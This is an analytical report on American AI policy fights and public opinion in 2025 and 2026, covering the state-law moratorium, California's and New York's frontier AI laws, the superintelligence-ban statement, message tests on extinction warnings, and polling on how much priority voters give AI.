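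Supporters of the ban, known as the moratorium, argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. In terms of securitization theory, they invoked a danger to the nation to justify removing rules. To fit the moratorium into a budget bill, Senator Ted Cruz tied it to funding, so states that kept regulating AI would lose federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure.

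Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed the moratorium. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31 percent. The poll's sponsor campaigns for child safety online and was fighting the moratorium, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, a margin that greatly overstates how united the Senate was. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed over the weekend on a milder version lasting five years, with exceptions for laws that protected children and musicians. Blackburn then withdrew and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so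 if every Democrat voted to strike it, four Republicans were enough. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a reporter's count that night of three likely Republican defectors. He also quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who called the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents and said that party leaders then arranged a nearly unanimous vote to reunite their side before the vote on the full bill.

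The people who won it were mostly officials and organized groups:

- Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the provision, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* notes. StateScoop adds more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states.
- Conservative activists worked on Republican senators. One of them, Mike Davis, urged listeners of Steve Bannon's podcast to call their senators, and texted Trump advising neutrality, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).
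- Advocacy groups warned that states stood to lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband program, and not just of $500 million in new money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) judges that Cruz's link to broadband funds backfired.
- Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia, who is suing a chatbot company over the suicide of a 14-year-old son.

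Demand Progress (2025), which led a coalition of more than 140 groups, says its campaigns prompted over 100,000 people to warn Congress about reckless AI policies. That is roughly one American adult in 2,600, a far smaller share than opposed the moratorium when asked, but polls don't record this kind of mobilization.

Public opinion shows no sign of having shifted much between May, when the House passed the moratorium, and July, when the Senate removed it, but the opposition had organized by then. The two votes are not fully comparable, because House members voted on the entire budget bill and senators voted on this provision alone. State officials were also defending their own powers, and many would probably have done so whatever the polls said. Public opinion helped the opposition mainly by ensuring that Republicans who broke with the party would not be punished for it by their voters.

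Fear of catastrophe had little to do with the outcome. Mowshowitz, who does fear catastrophe, observed that opponents of the moratorium almost never mentioned it and talked instead about children, copyright, privacy and the power of large technology companies. They also had the easier task of blocking a measure. Their coalition, which stretched from labor unions to Bannon, would have struggled to write a law. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want", Amba Kak says in the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, adding that the harder question is what they do want.

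After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws 99 to 1, Republican leaders tried to revive it that autumn in the annual defense bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. This was weaker than the moratorium because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Trump did not need a vote to issue it. The order also called for a draft federal law to override state rules, except on child safety, the subject on which the moratorium's opponents had been most effective.

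### The laws that passed

California and New York adopted laws on the most advanced AI models in 2025. If the July vote had gone the other way, the states could not have enforced those laws without risking federal money.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to recommend something better, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which made it a legal duty to follow safety practices that several companies had adopted voluntarily. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 leaves out the most contested parts of SB 1047, including the requirement that developers be able to shut a model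 down and the special liability for disasters.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Industry lobbied against it too, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, urged lawmakers to withdraw it. The original text barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The signed version requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

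Both laws are ordinary in procedure and content. Legislators passed them in the usual way, and they mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. Neither law lets the state stop a company from training a model. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", but its definition starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, which is far below human extinction.

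The two laws show that a supportive public can get some legislation passed. But the governor vetoed the stricter bill even though Californians had backed it by more than two to one in the joint poll. The later bill he signed was milder, and by then he had expert advice to cite.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a shorter and more drastic statement on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks) until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable.

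The first signatories were unusually varied. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry, Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti, five Nobel laureates, and the former American security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. Like most signatories of the 2023 texts, they could only make what Floyd calls a securitizing request. They asked governments to outlaw research that several of the world's richest companies were openly pursuing.

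To show that the public agreed, the institute released a survey of 2,000 adults. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed them by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October. The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

| View of "superhuman AI" | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | 64% (including 30% never) |
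| In between | 16% |
| Develop it as companies normally would, or as fast as possible | 16% (including 5% as fast as possible) |

In a separate question in 2025, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. In 2023, only 24 percent thought it a good idea to ban new AI research. The 2025 proposal was much narrower and was conditional, and both differences probably matter more than the two-year gap. Even so, a majority supported a measure that would count as extraordinary in content.

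Before answering, respondents had read a description of superhuman AI, including a statement that it might follow human-level AI within months or weeks, and had rated a list of benefits and a list of dangers. The description was reasonably balanced, but most Americans would not have encountered these ideas before, so the answers show what people think after a short lesson rather than what they already thought.

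Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Bryson Gillette asked about each approach to AI development separately. Among people who work in AI, "heavily regulated" development was the most popular, yet 52 percent also supported unrestricted development, so at least some must have endorsed both. When asked whether possible human extinction was a good or bad reason not to build superhuman AI, 23 percent of all adults called it a bad reason. A few may not mind extinction, but most presumably doubted it would happen or misread the question.

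People who scored well on a quiz about AI's abilities were more worried, and the institute presented this as a sign that knowledge leads to caution. However, the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. Someone already afraid of AI would be more likely to give those answers.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the survey's result. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the survey supports a figure of 64 percent. Tegmark's figure counts everyone except the 5 percent who wanted development as fast as possible, so it includes people who were content to let companies proceed as usual, people in between, and people who were unsure.

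By the end of 2025 no national government had imposed such a prohibition, and the American government had an official plan to win the global AI race. Unlike SB 1047 or the moratorium, the statement was never put before a legislature or official who had to accept or reject it. It did not specify which government should act, which law should contain the ban, or how much capability would count as superintelligence. Its failure to produce a ban in two months is therefore weak evidence of how legislators would have voted on a real proposal.

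The statement treats the public differently from any of the theories of securitization. It requires public consent to lift the prohibition but doesn't specify whose consent is needed to impose it. Once such a ban existed, public worry about AI would be enough to keep it in place, even if people did nothing about it, because companies would have to win them over before resuming the prohibited work. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "buy-in", and a poll showing majority support for resuming would raise the same doubts as the current polls showing majority opposition.

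## Why warnings of extinction move few people to act: surveys and message tests

By late 2025 most Americans told pollsters that they wanted advanced AI paused or banned until it was safe, but very few were doing anything to bring that about. Some campaigners began to suspect that the warning of extinction was itself to blame. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made the fullest case that talking about extinction is a poor way to get people to act. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, and to use the resulting public pressure to win rules that would also guard against catastrophe.

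The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to turn public alarm about AI into action, and to raise that alarm in the first place. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All of them take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had little reason to want the warning to fail. But three months before it ran the message test, Seismic was already promoting a focus on everyday harms as the way to reach people, the approach the test supports.

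### Looking for likely activists

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) and published the results in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). As a problem in its own right, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People worried much more when the question connected AI to something they already cared about: 60 percent were concerned that it will replace human relationships, and 57 percent that it will cause mass unemployment. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many of them see AI as one more part of a system that already works against them.

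In a follow-up study, Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank that worked with Seismic, reports that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries surveyed earlier, and were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment.

To find likely activists, Seismic asked respondents fifteen questions, each answered on a scale between two opposed statements. The researchers condensed the overlapping answers into fewer dimensions and sorted people with similar scores into twenty groups. They then chose five groups whose members worried about AI or their own jobs and also tended to take civic action. The paper focuses on two of these.

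"Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, are well educated, use AI heavily and join protests much more often than others in their countries. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are somewhat older and wealthier. They vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations, and they are the group most likely to want more regulation (60 percent). Together the two groups make up roughly one in ten adults across the five countries.

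But these civic habits are general, so a person who marches for the climate and worries about AI will not necessarily march over AI. Both groups are at best potential members of an issue public on AI.

### The message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) to test 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw a given message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message picked as strongest and weakest equally often scores about zero.

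Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to reject than to choose the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. The abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the results. It was last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

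MaxDiff makes people who would rate every message "important" choose which matters more, but it yields only a ranking. Extinction comes last if 40 percent of people would sign a petition over jobs and 35 percent over extinction, and also if the figures are 4 percent and 1 percent. A campaigner would want to know which is true. Averages can also hide a minority who respond strongly. Most existing AI safety activists joined because of the extinction warning, as the authors acknowledge, and a message that does not move most people may still be the only one that gets a few of them to protest.

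Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. Without a single line about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have averaged about zero instead of scoring below it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although these weapons also threaten mass death, so the scale of the harm can't be the only reason the extinction messages did poorly.

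The test's main limitation is that respondents only predicted what would move them, which people often get wrong. Nobody signed or sent anything. The researchers' own focus groups also raise doubts about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and likewise found widespread pessimism about AI and jobs, although AI has not become a strongly polarizing political issue in those countries.

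A trial reported in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index that set the strongest theme, environmental harm, at 100, jobs scored 58 and extinction scored 14, the lowest of all. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, though signing took a few seconds and the researchers had put the petition in front of them.

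The two tests gave different results for jobs, perhaps because the countries and the lists of themes differed, but extinction came last in both. This is fairly good evidence that extinction is a weak opening message for the general public.

It also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants emergency measures. A parent who campaigns against companion chatbots has accepted that they threaten children, but not necessarily that AI threatens humanity's survival. Trippenbach and colleagues hope the remedies will overlap, since safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules could address both dangers. They admit that such campaigns might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even if the remedies did overlap, they would all be ordinary regulation. A government that banned the training of large models in the name of a public mobilized this way would be going beyond what people had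 agreed to.

### What happens when people hear the warning

An older objection to talk of extinction is that it distracts people from harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

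The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the much larger third experiment.

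People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, even though existential harms could mean the end of humanity. This may be because the scale stopped at ten, so people who had already rated present harms near the top couldn't rate extinction much higher.

These results are evidence against the argument that warnings of extinction distract individual readers from AI's present harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this but adds that research funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift to speculative dangers. Hoes and Gilardi also included a petition among their outcomes, but their article is about beliefs.

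Newer experiments also suggest that the warning can change minds. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, since the data were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they had not. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, although much of the packet was about that risk. The researchers compared the same people before and after reading, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

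Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard that March. The speaker was Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The answer options were wide bands, so a small shift in opinion could move the median a long way, and the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people did not change their estimates. Newcomers changed theirs most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject giving a higher estimate and none a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

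The people who chose to spend an evening on a book about extinction were an unusual audience, and 93 percent of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Still, people in all these experiments moved, on average, toward agreeing with the warning, though none of the experiments shows that they went on to do anything about it.

### Proposed reasons for inaction

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this inaction partly to the fear of death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing view of the world. Someone who reads that AI will kill everyone would therefore dismiss the message. Their evidence comes from other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising, and they concede that they have no direct experiment on AI. The theory itself is also open to doubt, since about 20 laboratories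 repeated one of its classic experiments in a project called Many Labs 4 and found no effect.

*Effective AI Outreach*, a proposal for campaigners, notes that in 2023 polls, more than twice as many Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years as worried a lot about AI in daily life. People who thought extinction likely but didn't worry a lot may have been suppressing the thought, which would support the theory. They may also have been guessing when the interviewer asked, or have felt no daily dread about something decades away.

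Nuclear war is a harder case for the theory because it also brings death to mind, yet the freeze campaign drew huge crowds to the streets of New York. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that Hiroshima, Nagasaki and memories of the Second World War had made that danger concrete. This is a reasonable defense of their point about personal experience, but not of their point about death.

They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every six months. After a year it has grown fourfold, and someone who expects the same absolute increase each year will predict that it will reach 16 times its original level after five years. The true figure is 1,024 times. Psychologists have repeatedly found this error, even among educated people who know about it. Nobody seems to have shown that people who avoid the error worry more about AI or do more about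 it. At most, the error would explain why people think the danger is far off, but not why those who already think it is close don't act.

The third suggestion is that people cannot picture a victim of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues have some evidence for this from AI itself. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then jumped in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are a crude measure, and many people may only have been following the news.

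When there is no victim yet, a campaign may also be unable to move people to act by having them imagine one. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tried this with climate change, giving 1,654 American parents either a factual report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or one that purported to come from their own future child. Both letters increased sympathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. News of a real death may still move people to act.

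People may also fail to act because they think acting would make no difference. Seismic's respondents described technological change as something that happens to them, and in a King's College London survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, 70 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. More direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,200 Americans, in which a frightening article about AI raised readers' sense of risk the most, but a more hopeful one won the most support for regulation. This was partly because its readers were more confident afterwards that regulation would work. The frightening article won more support for a six-month pause. If that result holds up, campaigners face an awkward choice between a hopeful tone, which helps win support for ordinary rules, and a frightening one, which helps win support for drastic measures.

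All these explanations assume that people believe the warning, but many probably don't, or not strongly. In October 2024, Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked Britons to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without suggesting any. About 9 percent mentioned AI, against 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has asked Americans a similar question since December 2022. In its latest round, 24 percent mentioned AI, but the sample was only 300 online volunteers.

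Not everyone who fears extinction thinks preventing it should come first. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but the median American put its chance this century at 5 percent, and participants thought the chance would have to be much higher before prevention became the top priority. Someone with those views can consistently vote on the cost of living. This seems a better first explanation than any of the biases, because it needs no hidden mechanism and matches what people say when pollsters ask them directly.

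### Did concern about losing control collapse?

In 2026, people in AI safety circles claimed that Seismic had found that public concern about loss of control over AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. If this were true, campaigners would have lost nearly half their audience while warning it.

There is no good evidence for the claimed fall. Seismic did its five-country fieldwork in a single month, June 2025, so its results could show a fall only when compared with an earlier survey that asked similar people in the same countries the same question, and no such survey is cited. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same Seismic report as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 percent. The only 67 percent figure in the Seismic Foundation's announcement of the report is the share of parents who would worry if their child began a romantic relationship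 with an AI.

Small differences in wording can make it look as if opinion has changed. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reported that 85 percent of 1,509 Americans surveyed a few weeks after Seismic's fieldwork were concerned. Like the AI Policy Institute in 2023, Verasight offered three degrees of concern and only one unconcerned answer. Comparing its figure with the 36 percent could give the false impression that concern more than doubled over the summer.

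Pollsters who repeated their own questions found smaller changes, and not all in one direction. In YouGov's polls, concern that AI would end the human race fell by about a fifth between April 2023 and March 2025. Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry about AI grew over the same two years, with the share of Americans who worried only a little or not at all falling from 72 to 56 percent. In a series by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, the share who say AI makes them feel worried has declined over three years to around four in ten. Voters in its research were also more likely to worry about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. Fear of extinction may have eased somewhat, but there is no evidence here that it halved.

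### From answers to action

PauseAI, the largest international group that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, held its biggest protest so far in London in February 2026, with about 300 people attending. A protest outside Google DeepMind's London office the previous June had drawn a few dozen, so the movement was growing from a very low base.

Nine percent of British adults named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction. That is nearly five million people, or about 16,000 for every person who joined the PauseAI march that day. The comparison is a little unfair, because naming AI as one of three possible causes is not the same as expecting AI to cause extinction, and most people never march about anything. But the nuclear freeze campaign went from a founding document to a million marchers in about two years, and the extinction warning had been front-page news for almost three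 years when PauseAI marched. A petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected six times as many signatures as PauseAI had marchers, though signing is much easier than marching.

Members of Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested a handful of them. In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both Stop AI and PauseAI have far fewer members than a trade union or a large environmental organization. Very few people act on the warning of extinction, though some of those who do will risk arrest or go hungry.

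More people act when it takes less effort or when the subject is different. In 2025, 100,000 people contacted Congress through Demand Progress's coalition, in a campaign where hardly anyone mentioned extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a recent drive to bring the extinction warning to a mass audience through social media influencers and film. By April 2026, the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube. People also act in private, where legislators have no way of noticing. For example, 42 percent of Britons told King's College London that they deliberately limit their use of AI, mainly for privacy and security reasons.

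The extinction warning has done better with legislators. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, had three full-time staff when it persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back measures against the most dangerous AI systems. It told them plainly that AI could cause human extinction, the message that came last in both tests on the public. In Roe's terms, the campaigners had bypassed the general public and gone to the people who can give formal support. Those parliamentarians gave public endorsements, which carry more political risk than saying yes to a pollster but much less than voting for a law that the AI industry opposes.

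## January to October 2026: worry grows, but priority depends on the question

By 2026, 72 percent of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Wider use did not reassure them, and on several measures they were more worried than in 2023. With congressional elections due in November, pollsters also asked more often how AI ranked against other issues. Some found its priority close to zero and one found it above guns and abortion, mostly because they asked in different ways.

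### How much worry grew

The strongest evidence that worry is growing comes from pollsters who repeated a question. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 64 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54 percent in April 2025. The share who said AI affected their daily lives had hardly changed, so personal experience probably does not explain the rise. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reported growing worry.

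Comparisons between different pollsters are less exact but reach further back. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss's respondents expected more good than harm from AI by 48 to 31 percent. But in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 43 percent of likely voters thought AI would be harmful for humanity on balance and 36 percent thought it would be helpful. This shift weakens one of Elsey and Moss's reasons for doubting that extreme positions had mass appeal. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), only 17 percent expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be positive, while 42 percent expected it to be negative.

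Opinion on the pace of AI seems to have shifted before 2026 rather than during it. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49 percent thought development was too fast. By February 2026 the figure was 63 percent, and 2 percent thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. That 8 percent is four times Pew's figure, but 16 percent of Pew's respondents were "not sure" and hardly any of AP-NORC's were, so some of the 8 percent may have been unsure but had to pick an answer.

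Worry also became more partisan. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, Trump's voters were more likely than Biden's to agree that AI could put humanity's future at risk. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ too much to prove that Republicans became calmer. But the Republican president was promoting rapid development, and Americans may have been following their parties' leaders, as they had over global warming in 1997.

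Support for rules was less partisan. In the Annenberg survey, 65 percent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fox News (2026) found in May that 77 percent of Republican voters and 83 percent of Democrats gave priority to protecting the public interest.

### What "human control" means to the people who want it

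About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Some may fear a rogue superintelligence that nobody can stop, as campaigners do, while others may want a human to make decisions such as whether to grant parole. The AP-NORC question does not distinguish between these concerns. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans, college admission and parole.

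AP-NORC also asked people to rate each priority separately, so they could call everything important. About as many wanted the government to protect American workers as wanted human control. None of these questions mentions extinction, so they cannot show whether fear of it, which had eased by March 2025, has since risen with general worry.

### The same public, asked in different ways

Salience depends far more on the question than concern does. Pollsters used several formats in 2026:

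- In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults its most-important-problem question.
- That month Pew asked which one issue people would most like congressional candidates to discuss. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026), half the sample answered in their own words and the other half chose from a list of five issues or wrote in another.
- In June, Echelon Insights had 1,012 likely voters choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16.
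- In October, Gallup had voters rate issues one at a time. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came out ahead, as Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, gives the figure for both the economy and healthcare as 50 percent "extremely important".

Healthcare appears in all these polls and makes a useful yardstick for AI.

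| Format | Healthcare | AI or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Open question: the country's main problem (Gallup, July) | 4% | under 0.5% |
| Open question: the issue candidates should discuss (Pew, July) | 4% | 2% |
| List of 16: the biggest issue (Echelon Insights, June) | 4% | 1% |
| The same list: the biggest or second-biggest issue | 13% | 4% |
| List of five: the issue candidates should discuss (Pew, July) | 19% | not on the list |
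| Each issue rated separately: "extremely important" (Gallup, October) | 50% | not among the top three |

The highest figure for healthcare is more than twelve times the lowest, although Americans can hardly have changed their minds that much between June and October. Judging by the first row alone, almost nobody would seem to care about healthcare, so a score of 1 percent for AI is not enough to show that voters are indifferent to it. However, AI trails healthcare in every row that gives a figure for both.

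#### Open questions

An open-ended question captures whatever people think of first. Gallup files answers about AI under "advancement of computers/technology", which 1 percent of respondents mentioned in April 2026 and less than 0.5 percent in every other month from January to July. People may name more than one problem, and the answers in July added up to 133 percent, so AI's low share is not merely the result of limiting each person to one answer. The most common answer, at 28 percent, was the government and poor leadership. As Wlezien argued, the question also partly measures how badly things are going, so people are more likely to name problems they think are already severe.

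Pew's wording was better suited to a new issue, because someone can want to hear candidates discuss AI without thinking it is the worst thing happening to the country. AI got 2 percent, as much as crime and slightly more than education or the environment, but another 27 percent had no answer. Pew's main report, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), left answers below 4 percent off its chart, so readers could easily have missed the AI figure. The cutoff is a sensible way to keep the chart readable, but it leaves out issues that are just starting to catch on.

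#### Lists

Pew's two half-samples show that offering a list strongly affects which issues people choose. Among respondents asked an open question, 4 percent named healthcare and 27 percent named the economy. Among those shown five issues, the shares were 19 and 47 percent. Few people wrote in issues missing from the list. About 3 percent wrote in government ethics or Trump, whereas 14 percent in the open version named government ethics, Trump or the integrity of elections. AI was not on the list either, and Pew counted anyone who wrote it in among the 3 percent labeled "something else".

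Polls that leave AI off their list of issues can't measure its salience. In February, for example, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) asked likely voters which of eight issues would matter most to their vote, and AI was not among them.

Listing AI as an option does not raise its score much, though. Echelon Insights included it, and 1 percent chose it. Puck, a news outlet that covers politics and business, used the same 16 issues in its *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). AI was the first choice of 2 percent in each, and its share of the top two was 4 percent in all three months. Most of these voters chose other issues even with "artificial intelligence" on the list, so forgetting about AI does not fully explain its low score in open questions.

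#### Ratings

When people rate issues separately, they do not have to choose between them. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters in Pew's October survey called the economy "very important" to their vote. Khatib repeats the 84 percent as "extremely important", which makes Pew's voters look far more worried about the economy than the 50 percent in Gallup's poll. Much of the gap probably comes from the labels, because "extremely" is a harder test than "very". Ratings are good for finding issues that many people care about somewhat, which the other formats miss, but they do not show which of the issues a voter calls very important would decide their vote.

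#### Comparisons between issues

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm run by the Democratic analyst David Shor. The firm found that AI had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion in importance to voters, and had risen more than any other issue over the past year. But AI still ranked only 29th out of 39 issues, and the five it had overtaken were half of the ten ranked below it.

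Rankings like this usually come from showing people a few issues at a time and asking which matters more. They measure an issue's average standing, which can differ greatly from the number of people who put it first. Suppose 100 voters rank ten issues and all of them put AI sixth, while five put guns first and the other 95 put guns last. AI beats guns 95 to 5 in a direct comparison, but when a pollster asks for the most important issue, guns get 5 percent and AI gets nothing. A candidate may lose all five gun voters by offending them but loses nobody by ignoring AI. In this example only guns have an issue public, even though AI ranks higher on average.

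In Echelon's June list, 4 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues, compared with 2 percent each for gun rights and abortion and 6 percent for the environment and climate change. This order broadly agrees with Blue Rose's. It supports the claim that AI outranks abortion, but both were close to the bottom.

Comparisons can also detect movement among low-ranked issues, which the other formats cannot. If AI climbs from 35th place to 29th for most people, the share who rank it first may not change. Blue Rose's finding that AI rose faster than any other issue is therefore compatible with Echelon and Puck finding no change between May and July.

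Even the cost of living, one of the public's leading worries all year, scored very differently across the formats. It drew 11 percent in Gallup's July poll, 14 percent in Pew's open question and 29 percent in Echelon's list. *Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that 48 percent of registered voters called it their top issue in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in the last days before the vote. Some of that increase may be real, because prices were rising. But AI was far from the top whichever question was asked. When AP-NORC asked voters about their priorities in October, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

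### Ten people in a thousand

Monthly polls can hardly detect a trend when results are near 1 percent. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults for *June Wave 1* (2026), so 1 percent of the sample was ten people. Gallup's four-point margin of error applies to results near 50 percent. Near 1 percent, the margin is less than a point in either direction, but that is still almost as large as the result. The rise to 1 percent in April and the fall back in May could reflect the answers of one or two people.

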